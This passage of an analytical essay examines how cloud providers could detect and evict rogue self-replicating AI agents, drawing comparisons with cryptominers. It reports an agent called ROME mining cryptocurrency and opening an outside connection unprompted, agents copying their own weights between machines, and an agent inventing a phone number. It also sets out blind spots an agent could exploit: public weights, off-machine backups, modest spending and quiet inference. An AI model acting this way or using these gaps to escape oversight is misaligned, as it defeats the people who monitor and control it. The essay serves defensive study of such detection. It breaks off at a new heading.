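A customer who rents a cloud GPU machine to run a model must first load the model onto it. Suppose a business serves Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to its users and goes from 5 machines to 20 on a busy morning. If each of the 15 new machines fetches its own 119 GB copy, the business legitimately transfers about 1.8 TB. A provider that investigated every transfer above 100 GB would spend its time on legitimate transfers by its largest customers.

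Palisade's argument is stronger for cloud providers, because most machines that can run a large model are in places where people run models. O'Reilly's objection still applies in one important case, when a GPU server is inside a hospital or bank and a security team is watching the network around it.

Even on a GPU cloud, the source and destination of a transfer can be more informative than its size. A download from Hugging Face looks like any other customer's, but a direct copy between servers that belong to unrelated companies and have had no earlier contact is much more unusual. Darktrace caught its miner with similar reasoning. In most of the successful runs in Palisade's experiment, the agent used this more conspicuous route, copying the weights directly from its current machine. A provider can see both ends of the connection and the number of bytes without reading the contents. It would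 still have to rule out contractors, company mergers and customers who use two clouds, and the experiment doesn't show how many false alarms would remain.

The size of model weights may be most revealing on home networks. In October 2026 Anthropic reported on whether agents could spread through cheap household devices. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model that completed the replication sequence on a simplified test network, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At over 1 TB, it was far too big for the devices, so it stayed on a separate server and installed the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on them. The models that fit on such devices could not reliably complete the whole sequence.

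Anthropic's researchers suggest watching for transfers of large model data and unusual traffic between devices, according to 24 Канал's *На этот раз дело серьезно*. That seems sensible for an internet provider, since a television box has little reason to send several gigabytes to one in another household. A cloud provider would see this traffic only if one end of it was on its own machines.

Large transfers also reveal only some of an agent's movements. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that uses the machines it compromises to run open-weight models or to reach further targets. A machine used only to reach other targets doesn't need the weights, so a search for large files would miss it.

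### Public weights and stolen weights

Knowing exactly which machines store a public model would be nearly useless by itself for finding rogue agents. Suppose 5,000 customers store a popular Qwen model, and five of the copies belong to rogue agents. Even a perfectly accurate check would return all 5,000 copies, and 4,995 of them would belong to legitimate customers.

Proprietary weights, such as those of Claude or GPT models, have far fewer legitimate copies. Outside clouds do host some (AWS hosts Claude on Bedrock, for example), but only in accounts that the developer has approved and that both the developer and the provider know about. The number of legitimate copies anywhere else is about zero, so one confirmed match there is strong evidence of theft. It would not show whether a person or an agent had stolen the file, but the provider would have good reason to act in either case.

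Stealing weights is also a separate task from copying public ones. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits autonomous replication into parts, including whether a model can extract its own weights from a controlled environment and whether it can deploy itself on new systems. Palisade's agents didn't have to extract their weights, because the files were already on the machine where they started.

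*Personality Self Replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, calls stealing weights challenging for current models, partly because the files are so large and some commercial labs have begun to add safeguards. Size helps the defender far more here than on a GPU cloud, since a lab knows what its servers should be sending out. A server that writes 5,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 1.7 GB of text a day. If the lab capped that server at 10 GB a day, a file the size of Kimi K3's weights would take 140 days to send. (I use Kimi K3 because developers of closed models rarely publish their sizes.) The cap would hardly affect normal work, but it wouldn't stop a thief who found another route, such as a backup system or an employee's credentials.

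Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself at present. That seems right for a thief with one rented server, but it is less reassuring if an agent, or somebody helping it, can pay for a cluster.

So the check works best against the agents that are hardest to create. An agent can avoid it by using a public model, and the best public models are only a few months behind the closed ones.

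### What a model host or a provider could check

The simplest way to identify a file is by its hash. In practice, two files have the same hash if and only if they are identical. A developer could give providers the hashes of its secret weights without revealing the weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file of that size from its hash. Hosts of public models can publish hashes for the same purpose.

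A model host could start with its download logs, which can record the file, the time and the network address of each request. If investigators already suspect a machine, the logs can help them establish when the model arrived and which other machines downloaded the same file from the same account. The logs are a poor way to identify a suspect machine because so many people download popular models. They also don't record direct copies between machines, which made up most of the successful replications in Palisade's runs.

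Encryption hides the contents of most transfers, so a cloud provider that wanted to inspect the files themselves would usually have to read the customer's disk or memory. Google Cloud already does something close to this for miners when it compares hashes of memory pages with those of known mining software. The same method could in principle work on weights. A 119 GB file fills about 29 million 4-kilobyte memory pages, and matching a handful of them would be enough to identify the file. However, a running model keeps its weights mainly in the GPU's own memory. A scan of ordinary memory would not find them there, though it might find traces left from loading.

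Privacy is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Customers put medical records, trade secrets and their own unreleased models on rented machines, and many chose their provider because it promised not to look. Some encrypt their disks with keys that the provider doesn't hold, or rent confidential machines that encrypt memory as well. A customer whose server has been hijacked would probably agree to a voluntary scan, but an agent that rents its own server would have no reason to. A compulsory scan for a short list of stolen files would be easier to defend than a general search, because it would reveal nothing about customers who don't have them. The provider would still need to be able to read everyone's files.

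Exact hashes also fail when a file changes, because altering even one number out of 122 billion gives a completely different hash. People often alter weights for ordinary reasons. They train a model further on their own data, compress it to fit a smaller GPU, or convert it to a format that different software can read. In *Votre boîtier TV premier prix, futur nid à virus IA ?*, Lautier describes how Anthropic's researchers had to compress Google's Gemma 4 and split its 26 billion parameters across 15 television boxes to make their household experiment work. None of those boxes held a file that would match the original's hash.

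A looser check could compare the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, or measure how closely a sample of its weights matches a known model's. This should recognise many altered versions. But it requires reading more of the customer's data than a hash does, and for proprietary models the developer would have to share information derived from the secret weights. For public models, most of the additional customers flagged would be innocent.

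Alteration can occasionally help the defender. If an agent runs an unusual version of a public model and copies it faithfully from machine to machine, every replica has the same rare hash. Once a defender has one copy, that hash is a much better search term than the original's, because few legitimate customers have a file that matches it. A defender could get the first copy without reading anyone else's disk, by running a decoy machine and examining what lands on it. 24 Канал lists decoys among the defences that Anthropic's researchers propose, as a way to inspect what a replicating agent delivers. None of this works against an agent that downloads the standard version, because its hash is the same as everyone else's.

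### What deleting the weights achieves

The argument from precedent rests on the assumption that removal sets the workload back. With public weights, the setback is small. If a provider deletes a machine with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on it, the agent can download the model again in about 16 minutes at 1 Gbit/s, plus setup time. That is a bigger setback than a miner faces, but it is only a delay. Asking Hugging Face to take the model down wouldn't help much either, since thousands of people already have it and could upload it again.

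Finding another machine with the right GPUs may well take longer than moving the weights. The transfer still slows down an agent that has to move often, and larger models take longer to transfer. At 1 Gbit/s, moving Kimi K3 would take three hours every time a provider removed it.

Stolen weights are harder to replace than mining software. If the only copy outside the developer is on the machine that the provider shuts down, the agent or its accomplice has to steal the weights again, probably from a developer who now knows about the theft. A single removal could then end the incident, which almost never happens with miners. Before deleting anything, the provider should preserve evidence and contact the developer, who can confirm that the file matches its weights and investigate how it got out.

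A provider that finds a copy of the weights can't know whether it is the only one. Storing 1.4 TB costs a few tens of dollars a month and needs no GPU. An encrypted copy in a storage account looks like any other backup until someone loads it onto a machine that can run the model.

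## Memory and long sessions: what a shutdown costs a miner and an agent

A miner loses almost nothing when a provider stops it. An agent's loss depends on what was on the machine, whether another copy exists, and whether the agent's accounts still work. An agent with a spare copy of its weights can start again on another machine, but it may not be able to continue what it was doing.

### Why a stopped miner loses only time

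Mining is memoryless because hash attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that the next $m$ attempts all fail is $(1-p)^m$, no matter how many attempts have already failed. In the forum post *Re: Hash/sec Throttling for Democracy*, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi, corrected a user who had imagined a computer 1% of the way to solving a block. Satoshi compared mining to flipping 37 coins at once and hoping for all heads, with the same chance on every throw.

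About every two minutes, someone finds a valid Monero block, and all the other miners drop the block they were trying and start on a new one. They lose nothing by switching, so a miner that a provider shuts down loses only the time until it runs again.

A miner's past earnings also survive a shutdown. Miners in a pool prove their work by submitting "shares", which are hashes that would have won a block at the lowest difficulty. *Analysis of Bitcoin Pooled Mining Reward Systems* (2011) puts the chance that a Bitcoin hash is a share at $1/2^{32}$, so the number of shares is proportional, on average, to the number of hashes computed. Pools for slower hash functions set an easier threshold. The pool records the shares, usually under the wallet address of the miner's operator, and a miner on another machine can add to the same total.

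### What an agent has to keep

An agent's state is everything it needs to continue from where it stopped. It consists of the weights, the KV cache, notes, task files, accounts, credentials, network addresses and relationships.

Running a model doesn't change its weights, so any other copy is as good as the one the provider deleted. Downloading a mid-sized public model again takes minutes on a fast connection.

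The KV cache is large, about 26 GB for 100,000 tokens in the earlier example, but the model can rebuild it from about 400 kilobytes of text, at roughly 4 bytes per token. Rereading that text takes at least 17 seconds on an A100. Legitimate agents also lose their caches routinely. According to *Agent Memory* (2026), which studies memory as a computing workload, a cache often doesn't last from one session to the next because servers run short of space.

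Agents keep notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a loop in which an agent writes information down, organises it and reads it back later. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a very simple version, a directory of files that the model Claude can create, read, edit and delete across conversations. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) lists two designs that are more elaborate: databases that retrieve passages similar in meaning to a query, and graphs of linked facts.

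An agent's notes are usually small, although a task may also involve a large dataset or code repository. Even a small file can take a lot of computation to recreate. *Agent Memory* reports that systems which condense an agent's history into short facts reduce how much the agent has to read later, but need orders of magnitude more model computation to produce those facts. An agent that loses a few megabytes of notes may therefore lose the results of many hours of GPU time.

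Unlike an agent's notes, its accounts and relationships depend on other people. An agent that has worked for weeks might have a cloud account, an email address, keys to several online services and a few people who answer its messages. It can copy a password as easily as its notes, but every copy stops working once the company that issued the password cancels it.

Eviction can most reliably destroy an agent's accounts and relationships. Deleting weights, cache or notes from one machine achieves little if another copy exists, but the company that granted an account can withdraw it everywhere at once. To replace the account, the agent has to sign up again, perhaps with an identity check, and if its email address changes, it has to regain its contacts' trust.

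This has two limits. A cloud provider can close only its own accounts, so an email address at another company keeps working unless that company acts too. Some tasks also need hardly any relationships. An agent that spends a week on a mathematics problem needs a machine and a way to pay for it, about the same as a miner.

### What repeated evictions cost

Supercomputer operators have long studied how much time a job loses when machines fail at random. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, derive a formula that also fits evictions. Suppose a task consists of $n$ segments, each $\tau$ hours long, and the agent saves its progress at the end of each one. Evictions happen at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and each restart takes $R$ hours. If saving takes no time, restarting begins at once and no eviction happens during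 a restart, then:

$$\text{expected time} = n\left(\frac{1}{\lambda} + R\right)\left(e^{\lambda\tau} - 1\right)$$

A single segment runs without interruption with probability $e^{-\lambda\tau}$, so the agent is evicted an average of $e^{\lambda\tau} - 1$ times before completing it. Each failed attempt wastes an average of $1/\lambda - \tau/(e^{\lambda\tau}-1)$ hours of work, plus $R$ hours for the restart. Multiplying this lost time by the average number of evictions and adding $\tau$ for the successful attempt gives the total time. The two $\tau$ terms cancel, which leaves the formula for one segment.

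Suppose a task takes 10 hours, evictions come every 5 hours on average ($\lambda = 0.2$ per hour), and a restart takes 45 minutes, the middle of the range that Palisade gives for one replication. An agent that saves nothing has a 13.5% chance of running for 10 hours without an eviction. On average, it is evicted 6.4 times before it finishes, each time losing 3.4 hours of work and spending 45 minutes restarting. Including the final 10-hour run, the task takes about 37 hours.

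If the agent saves its progress every half hour, the work divides into 20 segments and the total time drops to about 12 hours. The agent is still evicted about twice, but each eviction adds only an hour, including 15 minutes of lost work.

A miner has no segments to finish, so it behaves like an agent that saves continuously. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the expected time for $T$ hours of work becomes $T(1 + \lambda R)$. With a restart of one minute, 10 hours of hashing takes 10 hours and 2 minutes. The table covers other eviction rates.

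| Average time between evictions | Agent, nothing saved | Agent, saves every half hour | Miner, one-minute restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 12.8 hours | 10.4 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 hours | 37 hours | 12.1 hours | 10 hours 2 min |
| 2 hours | 17 days | 15.6 hours | 10 hours 5 min |
| 1 hour | 4.4 years | 22.7 hours | 10 hours 10 min |

Faster removal quickly makes a long task hopeless for an agent that saves nothing. If the agent saves often, most of the delay is restart time. In the 5-hour case, a miner that also needed 45 minutes to restart would take 11.5 hours, only about 35 minutes less than the agent.

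A longer restart brings the two even closer together. If the provider closes the account along with the machine, and a new account takes a day to get, an eviction every 5 hours means the agent that saves every half hour needs 61 hours and the miner 58. The provider gains much more by making accounts hard to replace than by destroying half an hour of work.

Saving takes some time in practice, but not enough to change this. Aupy and colleagues show that if one save takes $C$ hours and evictions happen $\lambda$ times an hour on average, the best interval between saves is roughly $\sqrt{2C/\lambda}$ hours. With a 10-second save and an eviction every 5 hours, the best interval is 10 minutes, so an average eviction would destroy about 5 minutes of work.

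The assumption that shutdowns come at random times matters more. If a provider found every copy exactly 5 hours after it started, an agent that saved nothing would never finish a 10-hour task, while one that saved its progress would finish in 10 hours and 45 minutes with only one restart.

### Language models on interruptible machines

Some legitimate customers already run models on machines that the cloud provider can take back at short notice. Providers sell this idle capacity as "spot instances", at discounts of up to 90%. Research on serving language models this way has measured recovery times, but under easier conditions than an eviction, since the customer gets a warning and keeps the account.

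The difficulty is greatest for models spread over several machines. *SpotServe* (Miao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first system for running such models on spot instances. A model with 120 billion parameters took more than two minutes to load from storage on AWS, and existing systems had to restart interrupted requests. SpotServe used the warning period to move the KV cache to other machines, so the model could continue from the last token it had written. It also rearranged the model across the available machines to reuse weights they already held. SpotServe cut the 99th-percentile response time by a factor of 2.4 to 9.1 compared with the best earlier systems, and it cost up to 54% less than using ordinary machines.

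*ShuntServe* (Jeong, Song and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the cache from text instead, which in tests was faster than copying in most cases. The main exceptions involved the largest model, with 70 billion parameters. Rebuilding its cache took 9.6% longer than copying at 64,000 tokens on one type of GPU, and was slower at every length on a weaker type. *ShuntServe* also prepares the replacement machine while the old group keeps working.

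The researchers tested the system on 24 AWS GPUs, replaying the most disruptive 50 minutes from six days of real spot-instance availability. The figures are requests completed per second.

| Model | No interruptions | Interruptions, no recovery system | Interruptions, ShuntServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.23 | 0.85 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.19 | 4.60 | 5.12 |

With ShuntServe, the larger model lost 9% of its throughput and the smaller one about 1%. The smaller model needs fewer machines per copy, so each interruption affects less of the system. But the requests averaged only about 1,000 tokens of input and output combined, and an agent in the middle of a long task would have to reread far more text.

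Replacing a machine and loading its share of the model took 111 seconds on average. AWS gives 120 seconds' warning, so ShuntServe could usually finish before the old machine shut down. But *StickyInvoc* (2026) notes that many scientific computing clusters reclaim machines with no warning, which defeats any method that saves state at the last moment. A provider evicting a rogue agent has no reason to give a warning either. Without one, SpotServe could not move the cache and ShuntServe would be down for the full 111 seconds. This is still a small loss if a copy of the text exists on another machine.

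Replacement machines can also be scarce. Jeong and colleagues monitored one AWS region for six days. Spot H100s were available 28.64% of the time, and the researchers never managed to get a B200. Spot machines are discounted spare capacity, so these figures understate what a customer paying full price could get.

Interrupting an agent wastes less work than interrupting one long request, because an agent's work consists of many separate model calls. *Bridging Agent Semantics with Spot Capacity* (Yu, 2026) proposes a service that would run each call on spare capacity and repeat any failed call from the same input on a reliable machine. Losing a machine would then waste at most the calls in progress. In a preliminary review, Yu classed 485 of 1,535 tasks from six agent benchmarks (31.6%) as strictly serial. Each step in these tasks has to wait for the one before, so every interruption delays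 the whole task. The proposal remains untested, and it leaves the recovery of tools and outside effects to the software that runs the agent.

### How agents save and resume long tasks

Agents on long tasks often stop and restart because the work outgrows the context window. VentureBeat, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". To deal with this, Anthropic had one agent set up a project and later ones work on it in steps, leaving files for the next session. For a harness built this way, an eviction is much like the end of a session, as long as the files are stored off the evicted machine.

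*SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, shows how little an agent needs to save. After each turn, SPROUT saves the virtual machine's disk and the text the agent has read and written. It doesn't let programs keep running in the background, so nothing important exists only in memory. To resume, it starts a new virtual machine from the saved disk. Each save adds only what changed during that turn, so saving after every turn is practical.

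*TenonAgent* (2026) sets similar conditions for shutting down an agent's working environment and rebuilding it later. A controller outside the environment keeps the conversation and the record of progress, and any files the agent will need after the rebuild must be in designated folders. If a task depends on a background server, TenonAgent leaves the environment running.

Other systems also save running programs. *Planarian* (2026) records both the files and the active processes in an agent's container. *DeltaBox* (Dong, 2026) reports returning to an earlier state in 1.86 milliseconds on average. It does this by copying a frozen process already in the machine's memory, so the speed helps an agent undo a mistake but wouldn't carry over to a different machine.

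None of this restores anything outside the agent's machine. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines 12 systems for saving and restoring agents, and describes one common type that saves the conversation and task progress but not the files or running programs. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a more thorough method, for agents that operate graphical programs, which saves even the browser's memory. This method still closes all network connections when it restores a saved state, and can't guarantee the same behaviour afterwards if outside services are involved. A website might also ask a resumed agent to log in again, particularly if it connects from an unfamiliar address.

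Resuming can also make an agent repeat an action. If an agent pays an invoice and loses its machine before recording the payment, it may pay again when it resumes, and the recipient may question the second payment. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a system called Crab that avoids this by storing the responses to completed actions and supplying them again after a restore. This works only if the stored responses survive. A miner that repeats a hash loses only a fraction of a second, and nobody notices.

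### When the only notes are on the seized machine

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a legitimate product that began with this weakness. The first version kept the harness, the working files and the session log in one container, and "if a container failed, the session was lost". Anthropic then moved the log outside the container, so if a harness fails now, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* says that the log is enough to reconstruct a whole run.

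A rogue agent with the older design would be in the 37-hour row of the example, or worse. A backup in the same cloud account wouldn't help much, since the provider can close the whole account. The agent could also lose access to accounts the provider doesn't control. For example, if the only copy of an email password was on the seized disk, the agent could no longer log in to that email account.

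Even the 37 hours applies only if something restarts the agent. A miner's operator, or a program the operator set up, restarts it, but a rogue agent has no responsible operator. If the agent's only copy was on the seized machine and nobody is helping it, it cannot come back.

The provider can't easily tell whether the agent has backed up its session elsewhere. The text of a 100,000-token session is only about the size of a photograph, far smaller than a copy of the weights, and could have left the machine at any time in ordinary encrypted traffic. So the provider shouldn't treat a network record with no large transfers as proof that no backup exists. It should preserve the disk rather than wipe it, because the agent's notes may list other machines and accounts.

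### When many agents share one store

Keeping the notes outside the machines also lets many agents share them. Anthropic runs many harnesses that store nothing themselves and read what they need from session logs. A rogue group of agents built this way would lose very little when a provider removed one machine.

Suppose 100 agents save to a common store every half hour, with the same eviction rate and restart time as before. Providers would have to remove about 17 machines an hour, and the group would still do 83% of the work it would have done undisturbed. But if the providers found the store and no backup existed, all 100 agents would lose their saved notes at once.

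The store could also help with detection. Many unwanted machines contact it, as they would a mining pool, but thousands of legitimate customers may use the same storage service. A cloud provider would see encrypted connections to that service without knowing which account they were for. The storage company could see the account and the addresses of the machines using it, but might have no reason to look until somebody reported one of those machines. Seizing a single machine could provide that reason, because the machine has to contain the store's address and a way to log in.

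Backups weaken this approach, since notes of a few megabytes are easy to keep in several places. If each agent keeps its own copy, any survivor can create a new store. But backups do not protect the accounts. If investigators lawfully obtain a store that contains passwords and keys, they can tell the companies that issued them, and those companies can cancel them however many copies exist. It would be best to cancel the credentials when the machines go down, before the remaining agents can use the old accounts to open new ones.

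## Telling a rogue agent's inference from a customer's

A provider has to establish what kind of computation a GPU is running and whether someone entitled to authorise it has done so. On a service that bans mining, identifying a workload as mining nearly always shows that it is unauthorised. But a provider that could identify inference perfectly would still not know whether a customer or a rogue agent was running it.

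Researchers made good progress in 2026 on recognising kinds of computation. Almost none of their work bears on authorisation.

### What GPU measurements can distinguish

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a monitor could detect that a GPU was training a model. They used nine readings that NVIDIA GPUs already report, such as power draw, temperature and memory in use, sampled once a second. None of these readings exposes the customer's data. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200, and trained a classifier to label each 30-second stretch as model training or not.

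The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else.

Inference uses only a forward pass through the model's layers, while training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An operator can spread that energy use over time but can't avoid it.

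Nothing comparable separates a rogue agent from a customer. If both run Qwen3.6-27B, both make the same forward passes through the same weights.

Rahman and Tajdari put their 352 inference runs and 36 mining runs in the same "not training" class, along with rendering and scientific computing, so the classifier wasn't designed to separate miners from models either. A provider might well be able to use the readings to tell a miner from a chatbot, since a miner's load hardly varies and a chatbot's rises and falls with use, but the 98.2% figure isn't evidence of that.

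Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, treated inference as a separate class. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time.

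In this study, though, the models running "inference" only read batches of text in forward passes and never wrote any. An agent's machine alternates between reading and writing, which load the GPU differently, so its power draw could look quite different. The models tested had at most 21 billion parameters, and none of the 25 non-AI workloads was a cryptominer.

A third study, *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026), did include a stand-in for a miner among the six workloads it recorded on an L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. It reported that all six could be told apart. The stand-in drew 87 watts, compared with 349 for training.

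A real miner probably wouldn't look like that. The stand-in used the same matrix multiplication as the training workload, and the GPU's reported utilisation was 0% throughout, whereas the real mining programs that Tanana tested kept a graphics card busy at least 85% of the time. The "inference" was a two-layer network with pauses between batches, which is very different from a language model. Benda and colleagues also give no error rates, so the study can't show how often a provider would mistake one workload for another.

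Two further studies show most clearly why this research doesn't carry over to rogue agents. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) fitted a detector to idle time and inference, the permitted work, and flagged whatever looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead measured the power supply of a whole simulated data centre. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs against a background of declared inference, at a 1% false-alarm rate.

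Both are meant for agreements that restrict training but allow inference. A rogue agent's inference would count as allowed, so a detector that ignored it would be working as intended.

Disguising training makes it harder to detect but slows it down, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests. An agent that only runs a model has no training to disguise, so it avoids this slowdown.

More detailed measurements can reveal something about which model is running. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that identified inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy. It increased running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which no paying customer would accept. Even without this slowdown, it wouldn't distinguish a rogue agent from the many customers who run the same public model.

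### The same program, authorised or not

In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested whether agents behave differently enough from other software to stand out. They studied office computers, where the unwanted agents are tools that employees install without approval. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Like an agent, an administrator's script keeps a connection open and runs commands.

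They tried two detection rules based only on behaviour, and both flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also looked up the remote service each program was connecting to, flagged no twins and found every agent in most of its runs. The argument about twins doesn't depend on these numbers, which are little evidence of accuracy elsewhere because the test used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads on a single Windows workstation.

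The argument is stronger in a cloud. The twins in that test could be identified because they contacted a different service. A rogue agent's closest twin is a customer's agent that uses the same model and harness and contacts the same websites. The two differ only in whether somebody responsible has authorised them, and no measurement of the machine can show that. A company can compare what it finds with a list of approved tools, but a cloud provider has no list of the agents its customers have approved, and many customers probably couldn't supply one.

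Practitioners seem to agree that a rogue agent's use of computing power is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, reached that conclusion after interviews with 14 experts. It also rated round-the-clock activity at an inhuman pace as a weak sign, because it is easy to mimic. An ordinary customer's agent would produce the same activity.

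### What the numbers look like across a fleet

Suppose a provider rents out 100,000 GPUs. Half run inference, and 50 of those run it for rogue agents. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured how many rogue agents there are, if any. Running inference on half the GPUs is plausible for a provider that specialises in AI. Bollinger and colleagues cite projections that inference would make up about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one third in 2023.

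If half of a provider's 100,000 GPUs run inference, and 50 of those run rogue agents, a perfect inference detector will flag 50,000 GPUs, of which only one in 1,000 runs a rogue agent. The detector rules out half of the fleet without missing any rogue agents, but the provider can't investigate 50,000 GPUs.

Now add a check on the account, such as whether its identity, payment and spending look normal. Suppose the check flags 90% of rogue agents and 1% of legitimate customers. The share of flags that are correct is then:

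$$\frac{0.9 \times 50}{0.9 \times 50 + 0.01 \times 49{,}950} = \frac{45}{45 + 499.5} \approx 8\%$$

That is 45 true flags and about 500 false ones. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 270 hours. A large provider could manage that once, but not if the check produced 500 new false flags every day.

| Test | GPUs flagged | Rogue agents among them | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
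| Perfect inference detector | 50,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| With one account check | about 545 | 45 | 8% |
| With a second, independent check | about 45 | about 40 | 89% |

The result in the last row depends heavily on the checks being independent. A start-up with a new account, a prepaid card and rapidly growing costs could fail several checks for the same innocent reason. If a fifth of the legitimate customers who failed the first check also failed the second, 100 false flags would remain, and fewer than three flags in ten would be correct.

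Applying the check to accounts instead of GPUs helps more reliably. Suppose the 50,000 inference GPUs belong to 2,000 accounts, because a few big customers rent thousands each, and every rogue agent has its own account. The same check then correctly flags 45 accounts and wrongly flags about 20. In practice, more than 1% of legitimate accounts would probably fail, since most are small and many are new. If 10% failed, there would be 195 false flags, which is still manageable. This doesn't work for an agent on a hijacked machine, because the machine belongs to an ordinary customer's account.

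Miners may be as rare as rogue agents, but an alarm about a miner is easier to follow up. Finding mining software on the machine is nearly enough to confirm the alarm. Finding a language model doesn't distinguish a rogue agent from a customer, because half of the fleet is running one.

### An agent that a firewall caught

In one reported case, a cloud provider's security tools caught an AI agent misbehaving. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the team trained an agent called ROME. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. ROME made its attempts in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could run code.

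Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of policy violations coming from the team's training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptomining. The team first treated it as an ordinary security incident, either a badly configured network or a break-in. But the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that caused it. ROME had used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection that gave an outside computer a way into the server. According to the team, no prompt had asked for either action, and the tasks required neither.

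The account is short, rests on the team's word, and leaves out how much ROME mined and for how long. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions.

Taken at face value, the ROME case is good evidence that defences built for other intruders can catch an agent, though they caught this one because it did things that intruders do. The team was running the model on purpose, so the inference was authorised and only what the agent did with its tools was unauthorised.

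If ROME had used the spare GPU capacity to run another language model for its own ends, there would have been no traffic resembling mining, and a model already stored on the server needs no outside connection to run. The extra computation would also have been hard to see. During reinforcement learning, a model constantly writes out its attempts at tasks, so those servers were already running inference all day.

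ROME's mining took computing power away from training, but according to the paper, the first sign came from the firewall, not the training curves. If ROME had run a model instead of mining, the team might have noticed training slow down, and the network probing and outside connection would still have set off alerts. An agent that neither probed the network nor opened an outside connection could have run its model for a long time before anyone noticed.

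The firewall alerts also identified only the servers responsible. The team needed its own logs to find out that an agent was behind the traffic. If a rogue agent had rented the servers, the provider would have had the same alerts but nobody to supply the logs.

### Identity checks

Since a provider can learn so little from the machine itself, it has to look at the account, and it already holds much of the data it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates using customer metadata and billing records as highly feasible, because providers already use them for billing and fraud detection. The main gap is that each provider sees only its own customers.

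Providers could start by checking identity, because a rogue agent has no passport or registered company. To pass a serious check, it would need a person to vouch for it or somebody else's documents. Several proposals would extend "know your customer" rules, which banks use against money laundering, to cloud computing. One of them, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), would have large providers verify the identity of customers above a set amount of computing power and ask what they plan to do with it.

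That threshold is meant for companies training frontier models, and an agent on a single A100 would fall far below it. A lower threshold would catch more agents, but it would also apply to students and small firms. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes that critics consider such rules incompatible with privacy law. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also points out that a customer turned away by one provider can try another.

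A form is of little use if nobody verifies the answers. Bollinger and colleagues describe a project called CRUX, in which researchers had an AI agent build and publish an iPhone app. The agent made up a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until the researchers went through the logs.

Identity checks also don't help against stolen accounts. The intruders who set up miners on AWS in November 2025 used the credentials of existing customers, so any check on the account holder would have passed.

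### Spending and billing delay

Many victims of cryptojacking find out from an unexpected bill. Such a bill should be a weaker sign of a rogue agent, mainly because a miner earns more with every added machine. The AWS intruders prepared groups that could grow to 999 machines, whereas an agent working on one task may need only one GPU.

At $1 to $2 an hour, an A100 costs between $730 and $1,460 a month. A student would notice that at once, but it is less than 1% of the bill for a company that spends $200,000 a month on cloud services. An agent that kept copying itself would make the bill grow more like a miner does, and the bill would be a much better signal.

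If the agent runs on a GPU that the victim already rents, the bill may not change, because providers usually charge for such a machine by the hour, however heavily it is used. The victim would see slower service, but might blame heavy traffic. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* raises a similar doubt about looking for unusual amounts of inference, since misuse might not need enough computing power to stand out.

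Bills also arrive late. If a provider updates a customer's costs once a day and the customer's staff check them the next morning, a machine that starts just after an update could run for more than a day before anyone sees its cost. In Palisade's chain of rented machines, an agent needed about 54 minutes per hop, so it could make about 26 hops in a day if every target were as easy as those.

A provider knows immediately when an account starts a machine, so it doesn't have to wait for the bill. If an account that has never used a GPU suddenly requests eight in a new region, that is worth checking within minutes. Miner detection already relies on events like this, and they would work equally well for detecting an agent that launches machines from a stolen account. They would not reveal an agent that behaves like a modest new customer.

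### Outgoing traffic

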